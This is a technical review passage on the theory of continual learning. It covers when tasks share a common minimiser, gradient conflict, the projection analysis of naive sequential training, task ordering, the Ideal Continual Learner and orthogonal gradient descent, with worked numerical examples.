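Much of the theory of sequential training assumes joint realisability, which is a stronger condition than the existence of a common minimiser. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025), for example, assumes that one parameter vector fits every training example of every task exactly. Squared error cannot go below zero, so this vector is a common minimiser.

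Tasks can share a minimiser without being jointly realisable. Suppose half of task 1's examples have a target of 0 and half have a target of 2, while every example in task 2 has a target of 1. The losses are (θ − 1)² + 1 and (θ − 1)². Both are lowest at θ = 1, where the loss on task 1 is still 1.

A classification loss may have no minimiser. If a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, its cross-entropy loss approaches zero as the parameters grow but never reaches it. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) uses an assumption suited to this case, joint separability, which means that a single parameter setting separates the two classes in every task.

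In practice, an approximate common minimiser may be enough, meaning a parameter setting whose loss on every task is within some small ε of the lowest possible for that task. If one exists and the weights add up to 1, any minimiser of the weighted loss has excess losses whose weighted sum is at most ε. Its excess loss on task t is then at most ε/wₜ, so joint training does well on every task if the weights are reasonably balanced.

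But when a common minimiser is only approximate, the Pareto front can still be long and include bad points, which an exact common minimiser would rule out. Suppose L₁ = 0.01θ² and L₂ = (θ − 2)². At θ = 2 the losses are 0.04 and 0, so this is an approximate common minimiser with ε = 0.04, yet the front extends to (0, 4). Joint training with equal weights ends near θ = 1.98. Naive sequential training on task 2 and then task 1 ends at θ = 0, which raises the loss on task 2 by 4 to reduce the loss on task 1 by 0.04.

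### Three tasks that agree only in pairs

Tasks can conflict as a group even if every pair is compatible. Consider a model with two parameters and the losses

L₁ = (θ₁ − 1)², L₂ = (θ₁ + θ₂)², L₃ = θ₂²

Suppose there are three tasks, each a linear regression with one example. The inputs are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the targets are 1, 0 and 0. Each task has a line of minimisers. Each pair of lines crosses at a different point, so the three tasks have no common minimiser.

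| Tasks | Common minimiser | Loss on the remaining task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 1 |

No point is on all three lines. Tasks 1 and 3 together require θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, so θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, but task 2 requires θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.

To find the front, write a = 1 − θ₁, b = θ₁ + θ₂ and c = −θ₂. The losses are a², b² and c², and a + b + c = 1 whatever the parameters are. Reducing one error therefore means increasing another, unless one of the three numbers is negative. The Pareto set is the triangle whose corners are the three pairwise minimisers, and the front is the surface

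√L₁ + √L₂ + √L₃ = 1

With equal weights, the best split is a = b = c = 1/3. This puts the joint optimum at (2/3, −1/3), where each task has a loss of 1/9. At any corner of the triangle, the average loss is 1/3. The optimum now depends on the weights. Doubling the weight on task 3 changes the split to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the losses to 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04.

A learner that had mastered tasks 1 and 2 at (1, −1) would see no conflict until task 3 arrived, and testing the tasks in pairs would not have revealed it. For convex losses with d parameters, Helly's theorem guarantees a common minimiser if every group of d + 1 tasks has one. That means checking every group of three tasks when there are two parameters, but the theorem is no help with a billion parameters because each group would need more than a billion tasks.

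### Conflicting gradients are not conflicting tasks

Multi-task methods that adjust gradients, such as PCGrad, treat two gradients as conflicting when their inner product is negative. This criterion compares the losses at a single parameter setting, whereas conflict between tasks depends on whether they share a minimiser.

Tasks 1 and 2 above share the minimiser (1, −1), but at (0, 1) their gradients are (−2, 0) and (2, 2), with an inner product of −4. Lowering L₁ requires a larger θ₁, while the steepest way to lower L₂ is to reduce both parameters. The tasks are still compatible at this point, because slightly reducing θ₂ alone lowers L₂ and leaves L₁ unchanged. A small step against the sum of the gradients, (0, 2), does this.

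Gradients can also point in the same direction when tasks have no common minimiser. At θ = 3, the parabolas θ² and (θ − 2)² have slopes of 6 and 2, so a small step to the left lowers both, but their minimisers are 0 and 2.

For smooth convex losses, we can tell whether the tasks conflict from their gradients at a minimiser of a positively weighted sum of the losses. The weighted gradients add up to zero there. Each gradient is itself zero if the tasks share a minimiser, but if they conflict, some gradients are non-zero and cancel only in combination. At (2/3, −1/3), for example, the three gradients are (−2/3, 0), (2/3, 2/3) and (0, −2/3), which add up to zero.

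Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, trained networks on a target task alongside different sets of other tasks. Gradient conflict correlated with worse optimisation, but had little or no correlation with performance on new data from the target task. Gradient conflict is therefore a poor guide to which tasks to train together if the aim is good performance on new data.

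It is also hard to measure when tasks have different inputs, as they often do in continual learning. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) studied networks that predict several properties of drug molecules. When every task used the same molecules, the similarity between gradients closely tracked the measured relationship between the tasks, with a correlation of 0.94 on one dataset. The match steadily worsened as the tasks shared fewer molecules. When they shared none, the gradients reflected differences between the molecules instead of relationships between the tasks.

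### Where conflict comes from

The simplest reason tasks may lack a common minimiser is that their labels contradict each other. If one task pairs an input with the output 0 and another pairs the same input with 2, no model that gives one output per input can fit both, however large it is. In linear regression with the input (1, 1), the two tasks' minimisers form the parallel lines θ₁ + θ₂ = 0 and θ₁ + θ₂ = 2, so each task has infinitely many minimisers but they share none.

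Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, tested contradictory labels on simulated electrical circuits whose trainable parameters were the conductances of the connections. Two nodes received input voltages, and the voltage at a third was the output. The first task paired the input (1, 0) with the output 1 and the input (0, 1) with the output 0, and the second task swapped the outputs. In one run, training on the second task raised the loss on the first from 0.081 to 0.494, while the loss on the second fell to 0.088.

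With two fixed voltages v₁ and v₂, the circuit's output voltage is always a weighted average p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₂, where p depends on the conductances. The circuit's many parameters therefore affect its output only through p. The loss is (1 − p)² on the first task and p² on the reversed one, so the Pareto front is √L₁ + √L₂ = 1. The square roots of 0.494 and 0.088 add up to 1.00, so the circuit is on the front and could have forgotten less of the first task only by learning less of the second.

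Ibrahim also drew second tasks at random, with targets y₁ and y₂ for the two inputs. Forgetting had a correlation of −0.935 with the contrast y₁ − y₂, but only −0.691 with the initial similarity of the gradients. This fits the formula for the output, because the second task's minimiser, p = (1 + y₁ − y₂)/2, depends on the targets only through their contrast. Gradients can therefore be a weaker guide to forgetting than the tasks themselves, but a large network has far more than one effective parameter, so the contrast may predict its forgetting much less well.

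Label noise can give two tasks different minimisers even when their correct outputs are the same. Suppose the correct output is 2 in both tasks, but errors in the labels give average targets of 1.9 and 2.1. The one-parameter model then has a different minimiser for each task. More generally, a linear model with d parameters has a single minimiser on any task with d linearly independent inputs, and noise will almost always make that minimiser slightly different for each task.

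This kind of conflict shrinks as the datasets grow. In the example, θ = 2 has an excess loss of only 0.01 on each task. More generally, Peng and colleagues prove that if the tasks share a minimiser for the expected loss on new data, then under standard conditions, with high probability, a single parameter setting comes close to the lowest training loss on every task. The gap falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n examples per task.

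Weight penalties can create conflict between tasks even without noise. Training often adds a term such as λ(θ₁² + θ₂²) to the loss to discourage large parameters. In the three-task example, tasks 1 and 2 share the minimiser (1, −1) without the penalty. With it, task 1's only minimiser becomes (1/(1 + λ), 0) and task 2's becomes (0, 0), which differ for every positive λ. A small penalty creates only a small conflict. With λ = 0.01, the point (1, −1) has an excess loss of about 0.01 on task 1 and 0.02 on task 2.

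Finally, the model may be too small. In *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on pairs of tasks that shared one hidden layer and had separate outputs. They varied the layer's width from 1 to 20 units and repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds. The table shows the average training accuracy on two of their four pairs, and the share of seeds for which the average loss came close to zero.

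| Hidden units | Pair A₁, B₂ | Pair A₂, B₂ | Seeds with near-zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100%, 74% | 76%, 76% | 0% |
| 3 | 100%, 95% | 88%, 86% | 0% |
| 4 | 100%, 99% | 98%, 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 95% |
| 7 or more | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100% |

With two units, the network learned A₁ perfectly at the expense of B₂, while with seven it learned every pair perfectly. At four units, 53% of the seeds reached almost zero loss, so a nearly common minimiser exists at that size and the other runs must have missed it. Their failures were therefore probably not caused by conflict between the tasks. No run succeeded at two or three units, which suggests but does not prove that networks of those sizes have no nearly common minimiser.

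Translation models show a similar effect of size. In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022), other languages harmed translation into English only in the smallest model, and only when the total amount of data far exceeded that model's capacity. A large model could benefit from the other languages. Its loss improved by more than 10% with 3.8 million examples of the language pair under study and 32 times as much data from other pairs.

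### Changing the model or the tasks

Whether tasks conflict depends on both the tasks and the model. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about difficulty. The same task can be trivial for one learner and hard for another, so we cannot judge its difficulty from a description of the benchmark alone.

Telling the model which task it is doing removes the conflict between contradictory labels. Return to the one-parameter model with targets of 1 and 3, and add an input s that is 0 for task 1 and 1 for task 2. If the output is θ + φs, the losses are

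L₁ = (θ − 1)² and L₂ = (θ + φ − 3)²

and θ = 1, φ = 2 makes both zero. A separate output head for each task does much the same job. The same remedy works for the three-task example. If we give task 3 an extra parameter θ₃ of its own, so that L₃ = (θ₂ + θ₃)², all three losses are zero at (1, −1, 1).

These remedies need information that may be missing when the model is in use. *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (2026) points out that a network with separate heads needs to be told which task an input belongs to so that it can choose a head, and that some continual learning problems do not provide this. A wider shared layer does not need this information, but it cannot fix contradictory labels for identical inputs.

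Creating a common minimiser also does not ensure that training will find it. In the model with the extra input, naive training on task 1 from zero ends at θ = 1, φ = 0. Training on task 2 then raises both parameters equally and ends at θ = 2, φ = 1. This leaves a loss of 1 on task 1, compared with 4 without the task label, but all the remaining forgetting was avoidable because a common minimiser exists.

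Whether tasks share a minimiser also depends on how we divide the data. With targets of 1 and 3 in separate tasks, the one-parameter model's tasks conflict. If each task instead contained half of each kind of example, both losses would be (θ − 2)² + 1 and the tasks would share the minimiser θ = 2. The examples would disagree just as much, but within each task. In an experiment by Korte and colleagues, a small network learned to imitate another network that gradually changed. Dividing the same sequence of changes into finer tasks, with the same total computation, altered which parts of it the learner retained.

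### A language model with little spare capacity

Marek and colleagues apply these ideas to language models in their capacity experiments. They start from published estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters could hold at most about three megabytes, far less than its training text contains.

In the most direct test of conflict, a small model was trained on mixtures of English and Spanish in varying proportions until its loss stopped falling. Varying the proportions amounts to varying the weights in joint training. No mixture gave a low loss on both languages.

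Both models in the earlier comparison on Spanish had 6 million parameters. The one that improved at Spanish without getting worse at English had originally been trained on 120 million tokens, or about 20 per parameter, which is close to the usual recommendation for making the best use of computing power. The one that could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English had been trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter. The strength of the penalty for changing this second model's predictions determined how much worse its English became in exchange for better Spanish.

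Whether the languages conflict is the same for both models, because models with the same architecture have the same task losses as functions of their parameters, and therefore the same Pareto front. The models differed in where they started. The heavily trained model was already close to the English end of the front, so any improvement in Spanish raised its English loss. The briefly trained model was far from the front and could improve on both languages. It forgot little, but its excess loss on English was larger to begin with.

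The researchers used a wider set of runs to separate the effects of training length and model size. They trained each model on Spanish until it reached a fixed target loss, and counted it as a failure if it needed more than 100 passes through the data. They repeated this with many penalty strengths.

- With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English.
- With a strong penalty, forgetting fell, but the small or heavily trained models no longer reached the target.
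- Among models with 6 million parameters, longer original training led to more forgetting.
- Among models of different sizes that started with the same English loss, the larger ones forgot less.

The comparison between sizes is better evidence that capacity matters, because all the models began equally good at English. A larger model has a lower Pareto front, so the same starting loss is further above its front.

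Another experiment trained models on general educational web text and then on mathematics. Larger models again forgot less for a given starting loss, both with and without the penalty. But a strong penalty, here on the original training data, reduced forgetting much more than size did. The models therefore had enough capacity to avoid most of the forgetting that occurred without the penalty.

These experiments are good evidence that small models can run out of capacity. They provide less evidence about large models, because most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and the only one with a billion-parameter model did not vary capacity. Marek and colleagues also inferred capacity from model size and original training loss, and did not measure how much information the models stored. Some of the failures under a strong penalty could be due to optimisation, because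 heavily trained models may be harder to train further for reasons other than limited capacity.

### Whether very large models have common minimisers

The best argument for assuming a common minimiser is that a model with enough parameters can fit all the tasks at once. If the tasks together have N training examples with linearly independent inputs, a linear model with at least N parameters can fit them all, whatever the labels. The three-task example has no common minimiser because it has three examples and only two parameters. Tsipory and colleagues say that joint realisability holds naturally in highly overparameterised models, which have many more parameters than they need to fit the data. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* argues that joint separability is a much milder assumption for deep networks than for linear ones, because a sufficiently expressive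 network can fit any finite dataset under general conditions.

Nair and colleagues take the opposite view, that tasks in practice rarely have a common minimiser and some forgetting is inevitable. Their experiments show that their method can handle conflicting tasks, but they do not establish how common such tasks are, because the synthetic regression tasks have different minimisers by design. Peng and colleagues, who assume a common minimiser exists, leave the question of how strong that assumption is to future work.

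The argument from counting equations fails for language models, because they are trained on more tokens than they have parameters. Marek and colleagues cite recommendations of 7 to 20 training tokens per parameter, and some models have been trained on as many as 60,000 per parameter. Such a model cannot memorise all its training data. It may have ample capacity to fit a small new dataset, but a common minimiser would also have to keep the loss on the original data at its minimum.

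Tasks can have a common minimiser without the model memorising their data. The next word in a text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model of English would have a loss above zero. English and Spanish text are usually easy to tell apart, and a large enough model could in principle predict each as well as possible. The two tasks would then share a minimiser without being jointly realisable. A larger model would not give two tasks a common minimiser if one rewarded short answers and the other rewarded long answers to the same questions, with nothing in the input to show which was wanted.

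A network can also fit the training data for every task even when the tasks conflict on new data. Two teachers might disagree about every essay, but if each marks a different set, a large network could memorise both sets of marks. The training losses would then have a common minimiser, even though the tasks conflict on new essays. Peng and colleagues note that, in general, a common minimiser for the training losses does not imply one for the expected losses, or the reverse. Mueller and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of clothing together with a second task whose labels they had shuffled at random. The training loss on the real task still became very small, but the network was less accurate on new pictures than when it learned that task alone.

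It is therefore reasonable to assume that an exact common minimiser of the training losses exists if the network has far more parameters than training examples, no labels contradict each other, and the losses include no weight penalty. For a large language model, it is more plausible to assume only an approximate common minimiser, and only for tasks that the model can distinguish and has the capacity to learn together.

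## Sequential training when the tasks share a minimiser

Joint training can reach a common minimiser with any positive weights on the task losses, but naive sequential training can fit each task perfectly in turn and still end far from any common minimiser.

The first two of the earlier three tasks, L₁ = (θ₁ − 1)² and L₂ = (θ₁ + θ₂)², share only the minimiser (1, −1). From the origin, training on task 1 changes only θ₁ and ends at (1, 0). Training on task 2 then lowers both parameters by the same amount and ends at (0.5, −0.5), where the loss on task 1 is 0.25. A second pass goes through (1, −0.5) to (0.75, −0.75), where the loss on task 1 is 0.0625. Each further pass divides this loss by four, so the parameters approach (1, −1) but never reach it.

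### Training to convergence as projection

In linear regression, gradient descent on a new task ends at the nearest point to where it started that fits the task. The gradient of the squared error is always a linear combination of the task's inputs, so training can move the parameters only in the directions those inputs span. The parameter settings that fit the task perfectly form a flat set perpendicular to these directions, so training takes the shortest route to that set.

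In their 2022 paper, Evron and colleagues used this to describe naive sequential training as a series of projections. Let θ* be a setting that fits every task, and let Pₜ be the projection that removes the directions spanned by task t's inputs. Training on task t then gives

θₜ − θ* = Pₜ(θₜ₋₁ − θ*)

A projection never makes a vector longer, so the learner never moves further from θ*. By Pythagoras's theorem,

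‖θₜ − θ*‖² = ‖θₜ₋₁ − θ*‖² − ‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖²

In the example, the squared distance to (1, −1) goes from 2 to 1 to 0.5 during the first pass.

The Kaczmarz method for solving linear equations follows the same procedure, satisfying one block of equations at a time. Mathematicians have studied it at length, but mostly to find how fast the distance to θ* shrinks, which can be arbitrarily slow. The losses are easier to control, because two nearly parallel solution lines stay close together even far from where they cross.

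The projection picture assumes a linear model, squared error, joint realisability (one parameter setting fits every task with zero loss) and training to convergence on each task. Under these assumptions, forgetting, excess loss and the loss itself are equal for each task seen so far.

### When two tasks cause no forgetting

Evron and colleagues prove that learning a second task causes no forgetting of the first, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle between the two tasks' inputs is 0° or 90°. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. At 0° the two tasks constrain the same directions, and at 90° they constrain perpendicular ones.

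With two parameters and one input of length 1 per task, there is a single angle φ. Suppose the learner is at distance 1 from θ* when it first finishes task 1. Training on task 2 reduces the distance to cos φ and leaves a loss on task 1 of cos²φ · sin²φ. After n passes over both tasks, the loss is

(cos²φ)²ⁿ⁻¹ · sin²φ

| Angle between the inputs | Loss on task 1 after 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 10 passes |
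|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.0075 | 0.0074 | 0.0066 |
| 15° | 0.0625 | 0.054 | 0.018 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.000001 |
| 75° | 0.0625 | 0.0003 | almost 0 |

The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the opening example are 45° apart, the angle that causes the most forgetting after a single pass. With more passes, the worst angle gets smaller. Tasks 5° apart barely disturb each other, but each pass also moves the learner only slightly closer to θ*.

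This helps settle a disagreement about whether similar tasks cause the most forgetting. Doan and colleagues concluded that similarity increases forgetting, while Ramasesh and colleagues found little forgetting in large networks when tasks were either very similar or very different. Evron and colleagues attribute Doan and colleagues' conclusion to a loose upper bound. They agree with Ramasesh and colleagues for a single pass through the tasks, and find that similar tasks are the worst case only after many passes.

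### Sequences that cause catastrophic forgetting

A single pass through many tasks can cause much more forgetting. Suppose the learner finishes task 1 at distance 1 from θ*, then trains on 100 more tasks, each with its solution line turned 0.9° further than the one before. Each projection multiplies the distance by cos 0.9°, which is about 0.9999, so the squared distance is 0.976 at the end. The last line is perpendicular to the first, so the loss on task 1 is also 0.976, close to the maximum of 1 for a point at distance 1. If the learner had gone straight from task 1 to the last task, it would have reached θ* and forgotten nothing.

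Evron and colleagues use a similar construction to bring the average loss on all past tasks close to its maximum. Consecutive tasks are similar, which keeps the learner far from θ*, and most tasks lie close to the first and nearly perpendicular to the last. With inputs and θ* scaled so that the maximum loss is 1, the worst-case average loss after k tasks differs from 1 by at most a constant times 1/√k. They call forgetting catastrophic when, as here, the worst case does not fall to zero as training continues.

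Repetition rules this out. If the learner cycles through T tasks in a fixed order, then after k training rounds (one task per round, and more than T² rounds in all) the worst-case average loss is at most

T²/√k or T²(d − r)/(2k), whichever is smaller

where d is the number of parameters and r is the largest number of independent inputs in any task. The proof relies on the Pythagorean identity. A high loss on some task means that the learner will soon make a large move, and every large move uses up part of a limited distance to θ*.

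The guaranteed convergence can be very slow. With ten tasks, the first bound drops to 0.1 only after a million rounds, or 100,000 passes. Kong and colleagues later proved a bound of order T³/k, which reaches 0.1 after about 1,000 passes if we ignore constants. The worst case cannot fall faster than order T²/k.

### Random task orders

Evron and colleagues also proved that if the learner instead picks each task at random, with repeats allowed, the expected loss on past tasks is at most 9(d − r̄)/k, where r̄ is the average number of independent inputs per task. This bound does not depend on the number of distinct tasks, but for a model with a billion parameters it is usually useless until the learner has trained on billions of tasks, counting repeats.

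The number of parameters should not matter much. The squared lengths of the moves add up to at most D², where D is the starting distance to θ*. The loss on a task just before the learner trains on it is at most R² times the squared length of the next move, where R measures the scale of the inputs. Over k rounds, the losses on upcoming tasks therefore average at most R²D²/k. If the tasks come in random order, the upcoming task is representative of all the tasks, so the average loss over tasks must also be this low on average during training.

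The learner keeps only its final parameters, and its last round may have raised the loss on other tasks. Averaging the parameters over all rounds would avoid this problem, but naive training does not average them.

In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) used the theory of stochastic gradient descent to analyse the final parameters. They showed that learning a task to convergence is the same as taking one gradient step of size 1 on a different loss, half the squared distance to the task's solution set. At (1, 0) in the example, the gradient of this loss for task 2 is (0.5, 0.5), so one step leads to (0.5, −0.5). Existing results about the last step of stochastic gradient descent did not cover steps this large, so the researchers proved new ones. The resulting bound is proportional to 1/k^(1/4) and does not depend on the number of parameters or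 tasks.

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) improved on the 1/k^(1/4) rate, and Tsipory and colleagues give its bound as 13/√k for losses scaled to a maximum of 1. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) also improves on the 1/k^(1/4) rate and reports agreement with a 1/k rate implied by work of Dereziński and Dong from the same year. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing a loss of 0.01 takes 100 million rounds at a rate of 1/k^(1/4), 10,000 at 1/√k and 100 at 1/k. The 1/k rate is the best possible in the worst case, so the theory of naive training is close to complete for random orders with repeats.

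The 2025 bounds also hold when the learner sees each task only once, in a shuffled order, so random order is enough to prevent catastrophic forgetting in a long sequence. Evron and colleagues point out that many continual learning benchmarks create their tasks at random, so forgetting may fade in a long benchmark even if the method under test does nothing to prevent it. Real tasks often change gradually, more like the slowly turning lines above.

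### Learning each task only partly

Before the latest results on naive training, Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, reached the 1/k rate by changing the training. They add a penalty for moving away from the previous parameters, so that on round t the learner minimises

½‖Xθ − y‖² + (λₜ/2)‖θ − θₜ₋₁‖²

where X and y hold the inputs and targets of the current task. A fixed penalty of λ = R²(ln k − 1) gives a bound proportional to (log k)/k. To remove the logarithm, they let the penalty grow:

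λₜ = (13R²/3) · (k + 1)/(k − t + 2)

The expected average loss over all the tasks is then at most 20R²D²/(k + 1).

Under this schedule, the learner never fully learns a task when it sees it, and relies on many small moves to get near a solution for all of them. For tasks with one input of length R and a sequence of 100 rounds, it goes about 19% of the way to the first task's solution set and less than 0.5% of the way to the last one's. Taking fewer gradient steps on each successive task has the same effect and the same guarantee. Both schedules require the learner to know the length of the sequence in advance.

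Levinstein and colleagues left open whether the penalty was essential or just made the proof easier. The 2026 results suggest that it is not essential for the rate. But a uniform penalty like this cannot do better than 1/k either, even on tasks the learner has already seen. To do better, the learner has to keep a record of which directions matter to which tasks.

### Choosing the next task

If the learner can choose the order, the Pythagorean identity is a reason to pick the task that will produce the longest move. Tsipory and colleagues study this greedy rule and another that needs less computation, which picks the task with the highest current loss. Both rules tend to put dissimilar tasks next to each other.

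Greedy task orders beat random ones in experiments. One experiment used 50 random regression tasks, each with 10 independent inputs and 100 parameters. Another used 50 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of labelled photographs, with a linear classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained network. The rule that needs less computation worked about as well when it estimated the losses from 1% of the data. The CIFAR-100 experiment also penalised parameter changes, so it did not test naive training alone.

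The guarantees are less favourable. If each task leaves only one direction free, a single greedy pass over T tasks ends with a scaled loss of at most 1/(eT). For general tasks, Tsipory and colleagues construct sequences on which both greedy rules perform badly. With 1,000 parameters and 999 tasks, the final loss is at least 0.12 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, and it stays this high for larger problems. Allowing repeats fixes this, with a bound proportional to 1/k^(1/3) for the longest-move rule. Starting greedily and switching to a random order once the moves become short also fixes it, and keeps the guarantee for random orders. In the experiments, this method did better than a random order but worse than a fully greedy one.

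Greedy ordering also requires access to at least a sample of each remaining task before training on it. A robot in a training facility may have this access, but a learner that has to take tasks as they come does not.

### The Ideal Continual Learner

Every method so far carries forward a single parameter setting. After task 1 in the example, any point on the line θ₁ = 1 would do, including the shared minimiser (1, −1), but naive training keeps only (1, 0). Peng and colleagues propose keeping the whole set. Their Ideal Continual Learner starts with K₀, the set of all parameter settings, and on task t computes

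Kₜ = the settings in Kₜ₋₁ with the lowest loss Lₜ

In the example, K₁ is the line of points (1, a). On this line the loss on task 2 is (1 + a)², which is lowest at a = −1. So K₂ contains only (1, −1), and the learner has found the shared minimiser in a single pass.

This works in general because we assume a common minimiser exists. Suppose Kₜ₋₁ contains exactly the settings that minimise all of the first t − 1 losses. The common minimiser is one of them and also minimises the loss on task t. The lowest loss on task t within Kₜ₋₁ is therefore the lowest possible anywhere, so Kₜ contains exactly the settings that minimise all of the first t losses. Joint training with positive weights has the same minimisers. The two methods may still pick different minimisers, which could perform differently on new data.

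The proof requires the tasks to share an exact minimiser. Without one, the learner may never learn a new task that conflicts with the old ones. The proof does not require linearity or convexity, and the lowest losses need not be zero.

Peng and colleagues also argue that the learner cannot safely store less than Kₜ, because the only minimiser the next task shares with the earlier ones may lie in the part it discards. The learner can reconstruct Kₜ from all the old data and losses or, if the losses are smooth and convex, from the equations ∇Lᵢ(θ) = 0 for the old tasks, so it does not have to store Kₜ as a list of points.

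### What it stores in linear regression

In linear regression, the set Kₜ is flat, so the learner needs only one solution θ̂ and a matrix K whose columns span the directions that no task has constrained so far. Every setting that fits the old tasks has the form

θ̂ + Ka

for some vector a. To learn the next task, the learner solves an ordinary least-squares problem for a, then updates θ̂ and removes the newly constrained directions from K.

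In the example, task 1 leaves θ̂ = (1, 0) and one free direction, (0, 1). Task 2 constrains that direction, so K has no columns left. K never grows as tasks arrive, but it can start out very large. With a million parameters and 1,000 independent inputs seen so far, it has 999,000 columns and nearly a trillion entries. Storing the 1,000 constrained directions instead takes about a billion numbers, no fewer than storing 1,000 independent examples. The learner needs less memory than it would to keep the data only if many examples are redundant.

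Peng and colleagues' second case is matrix factorisation, which resembles training a two-layer linear network. The learner stores a basis for all the data seen so far and adds one column to it for each new dimension in a new task's data. This determines how many units to add for the task, a number that methods for expanding networks usually set by rule of thumb.

Replay is an approximation that saves resources by keeping only a sample of old examples. Peng and colleagues prove that if the tasks share a minimiser for the expected loss on new data, then minimising the loss on the new task plus the losses on the stored samples comes close to the lowest total expected loss. With s stored examples from an old task, the bound on the error for that task shrinks roughly like 1/√s. But the bound also grows with the number of parameters, and it is informative only when s is much larger than that number.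 For a large network, the result therefore supports replay in principle but doesn't explain why small samples often work.

### Orthogonal gradient descent

Farajtabar and colleagues proposed orthogonal gradient descent in 2020 as a practical way to protect old tasks. Before each step, the learner removes the part of the gradient that would interfere with them. In linear regression, the update is

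θ ← θ − γ K Kᵀ ∇Lₜ(θ)

where γ is the step size and the columns of K are perpendicular and have length 1. Multiplying by K Kᵀ keeps only the part of the gradient in the free directions.

At (1, 0) in the example, the gradient of L₂ is (2, 2), and the projection turns it into (0, 2). With a step size of 0.25, the learner moves to (1, −0.5), then (1, −0.75), and approaches (1, −1). The loss on task 1 stays at zero. Peng and colleagues prove that in linear regression the method always converges to a solution of the Ideal Continual Learner.

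Several methods for deep networks apply the same projection to each layer separately. A layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of parameters. If every change to that matrix is perpendicular to the inputs the layer received on old examples, its outputs on those examples stay the same, and so do the inputs to the next layer. According to Peng and colleagues, these methods differ mainly in how they approximate and store the projection, and a method with a better approximation performed better in experiments.

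Preserving every layer's response is stricter than keeping the old losses at their minimum. A network can often compute the same outputs with very different parameters, and the layer-by-layer projection rules out most of these alternatives. The projection can therefore miss a common minimiser that the Ideal Continual Learner would keep.

### Linear classifiers

The projection view carries over to classification if one linear classifier can separate the two classes in every task. Since the usual classification losses then have no minimiser, the theory adds a penalty λ‖θ − θₜ₋₁‖² and studies what happens as λ shrinks towards zero. In this limit, as Evron, Moroshko, Buzaglo and others proved in 2023, the direction of the parameters matches that of a learner which projects onto each task's margin set:

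Cₜ = the settings θ with y(θ·x) ≥ 1 for every example (x, y) in task t

where the label y is 1 or −1. For the single example x = (1, 1) with label 1, the margin set is the half-plane θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ 1. Unlike in regression, a learner that is already inside the set does not move at all.

Margin sets of linear classifiers are convex, so a projection still never takes the learner further from a joint solution. The 2023 work proved that forgetting vanishes under cyclic and random orders. Its bound for random orders shrinks exponentially, like

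exp(−k/(4T‖θ*‖²R²))

but can take a very long time to become small if the classes are hard to separate, since ‖θ*‖ is then large. The 2025 paper by Evron and colleagues adds a bound proportional to ‖θ*‖²R²/k^(1/4), whose rate does not depend on how hard the classes are to separate. It holds with or without repeated tasks.

### Deep networks without bias terms

*Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* extends the projection result to networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number c multiplies the output by cʳ for some fixed r, such as an r-layer ReLU network with no bias terms. With a vanishing penalty, training again amounts to projecting onto each task's margin set. These sets are generally not convex, so there may be several nearest points, and a projection can take the learner further from a joint solution.

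Two tasks and four parameters are enough for permanent failure. The model in the paper's counterexample is

f(x) = (u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂

and each task has a single example with label 1. The inputs are close to (1/9, 1) and (1/9, −1). Both examples agree that x₁ should count positively, so giving x₁ a weight a little above 9 solves both tasks. But a weight of about 1 or −1 on x₂ solves either task alone with a much smaller change in the parameters. Starting from zero, the learner only ever changes u₂ and v₂. It switches the sign of the second weight back and forth, and however long it trains, it always misclassifies one of the two examples.

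If the two weights were the parameters, the model could make the same predictions, but the margin sets would be convex and alternating between the tasks would lead to a joint solution. The failure therefore comes from how the model represents its weights, not from a conflict between the tasks. It also persists under small changes to the inputs.

The paper does prove convergence for learners that start close enough to a joint solution. The assumptions are joint separability and a model whose outputs and gradients change at a limited rate as the parameters vary. With M tasks in random order, the expected distance to the set of joint solutions then shrinks at least as fast as

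exp(−k r² / (4M G² ‖θ*‖²))

where G limits how quickly the outputs can change. Ordinary ReLU networks are not smooth enough for this theorem, though networks with squared ReLU activations can be. Adding layers increases r, but usually increases G much faster, so the guarantee gets weaker with depth.

The paper suggests that large pretrained models may start close to a joint solution, because they often do reasonably well on new tasks before any further training. This is plausible, but a low starting loss does not show that the parameters are close enough for the theorem to apply. How close they must be depends on constants that are hard to estimate for a large network.

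### Gradient descent on a wide network

These projection results all assume that the learner trains fully on each task. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2026) instead analyses plain gradient descent that stops early. The network has one hidden layer with squared activations and fixed output weights. In each task, each class consists of two noisy clusters on opposite sides of the origin, so no linear classifier can separate the classes. The clusters of different tasks lie in perpendicular directions.

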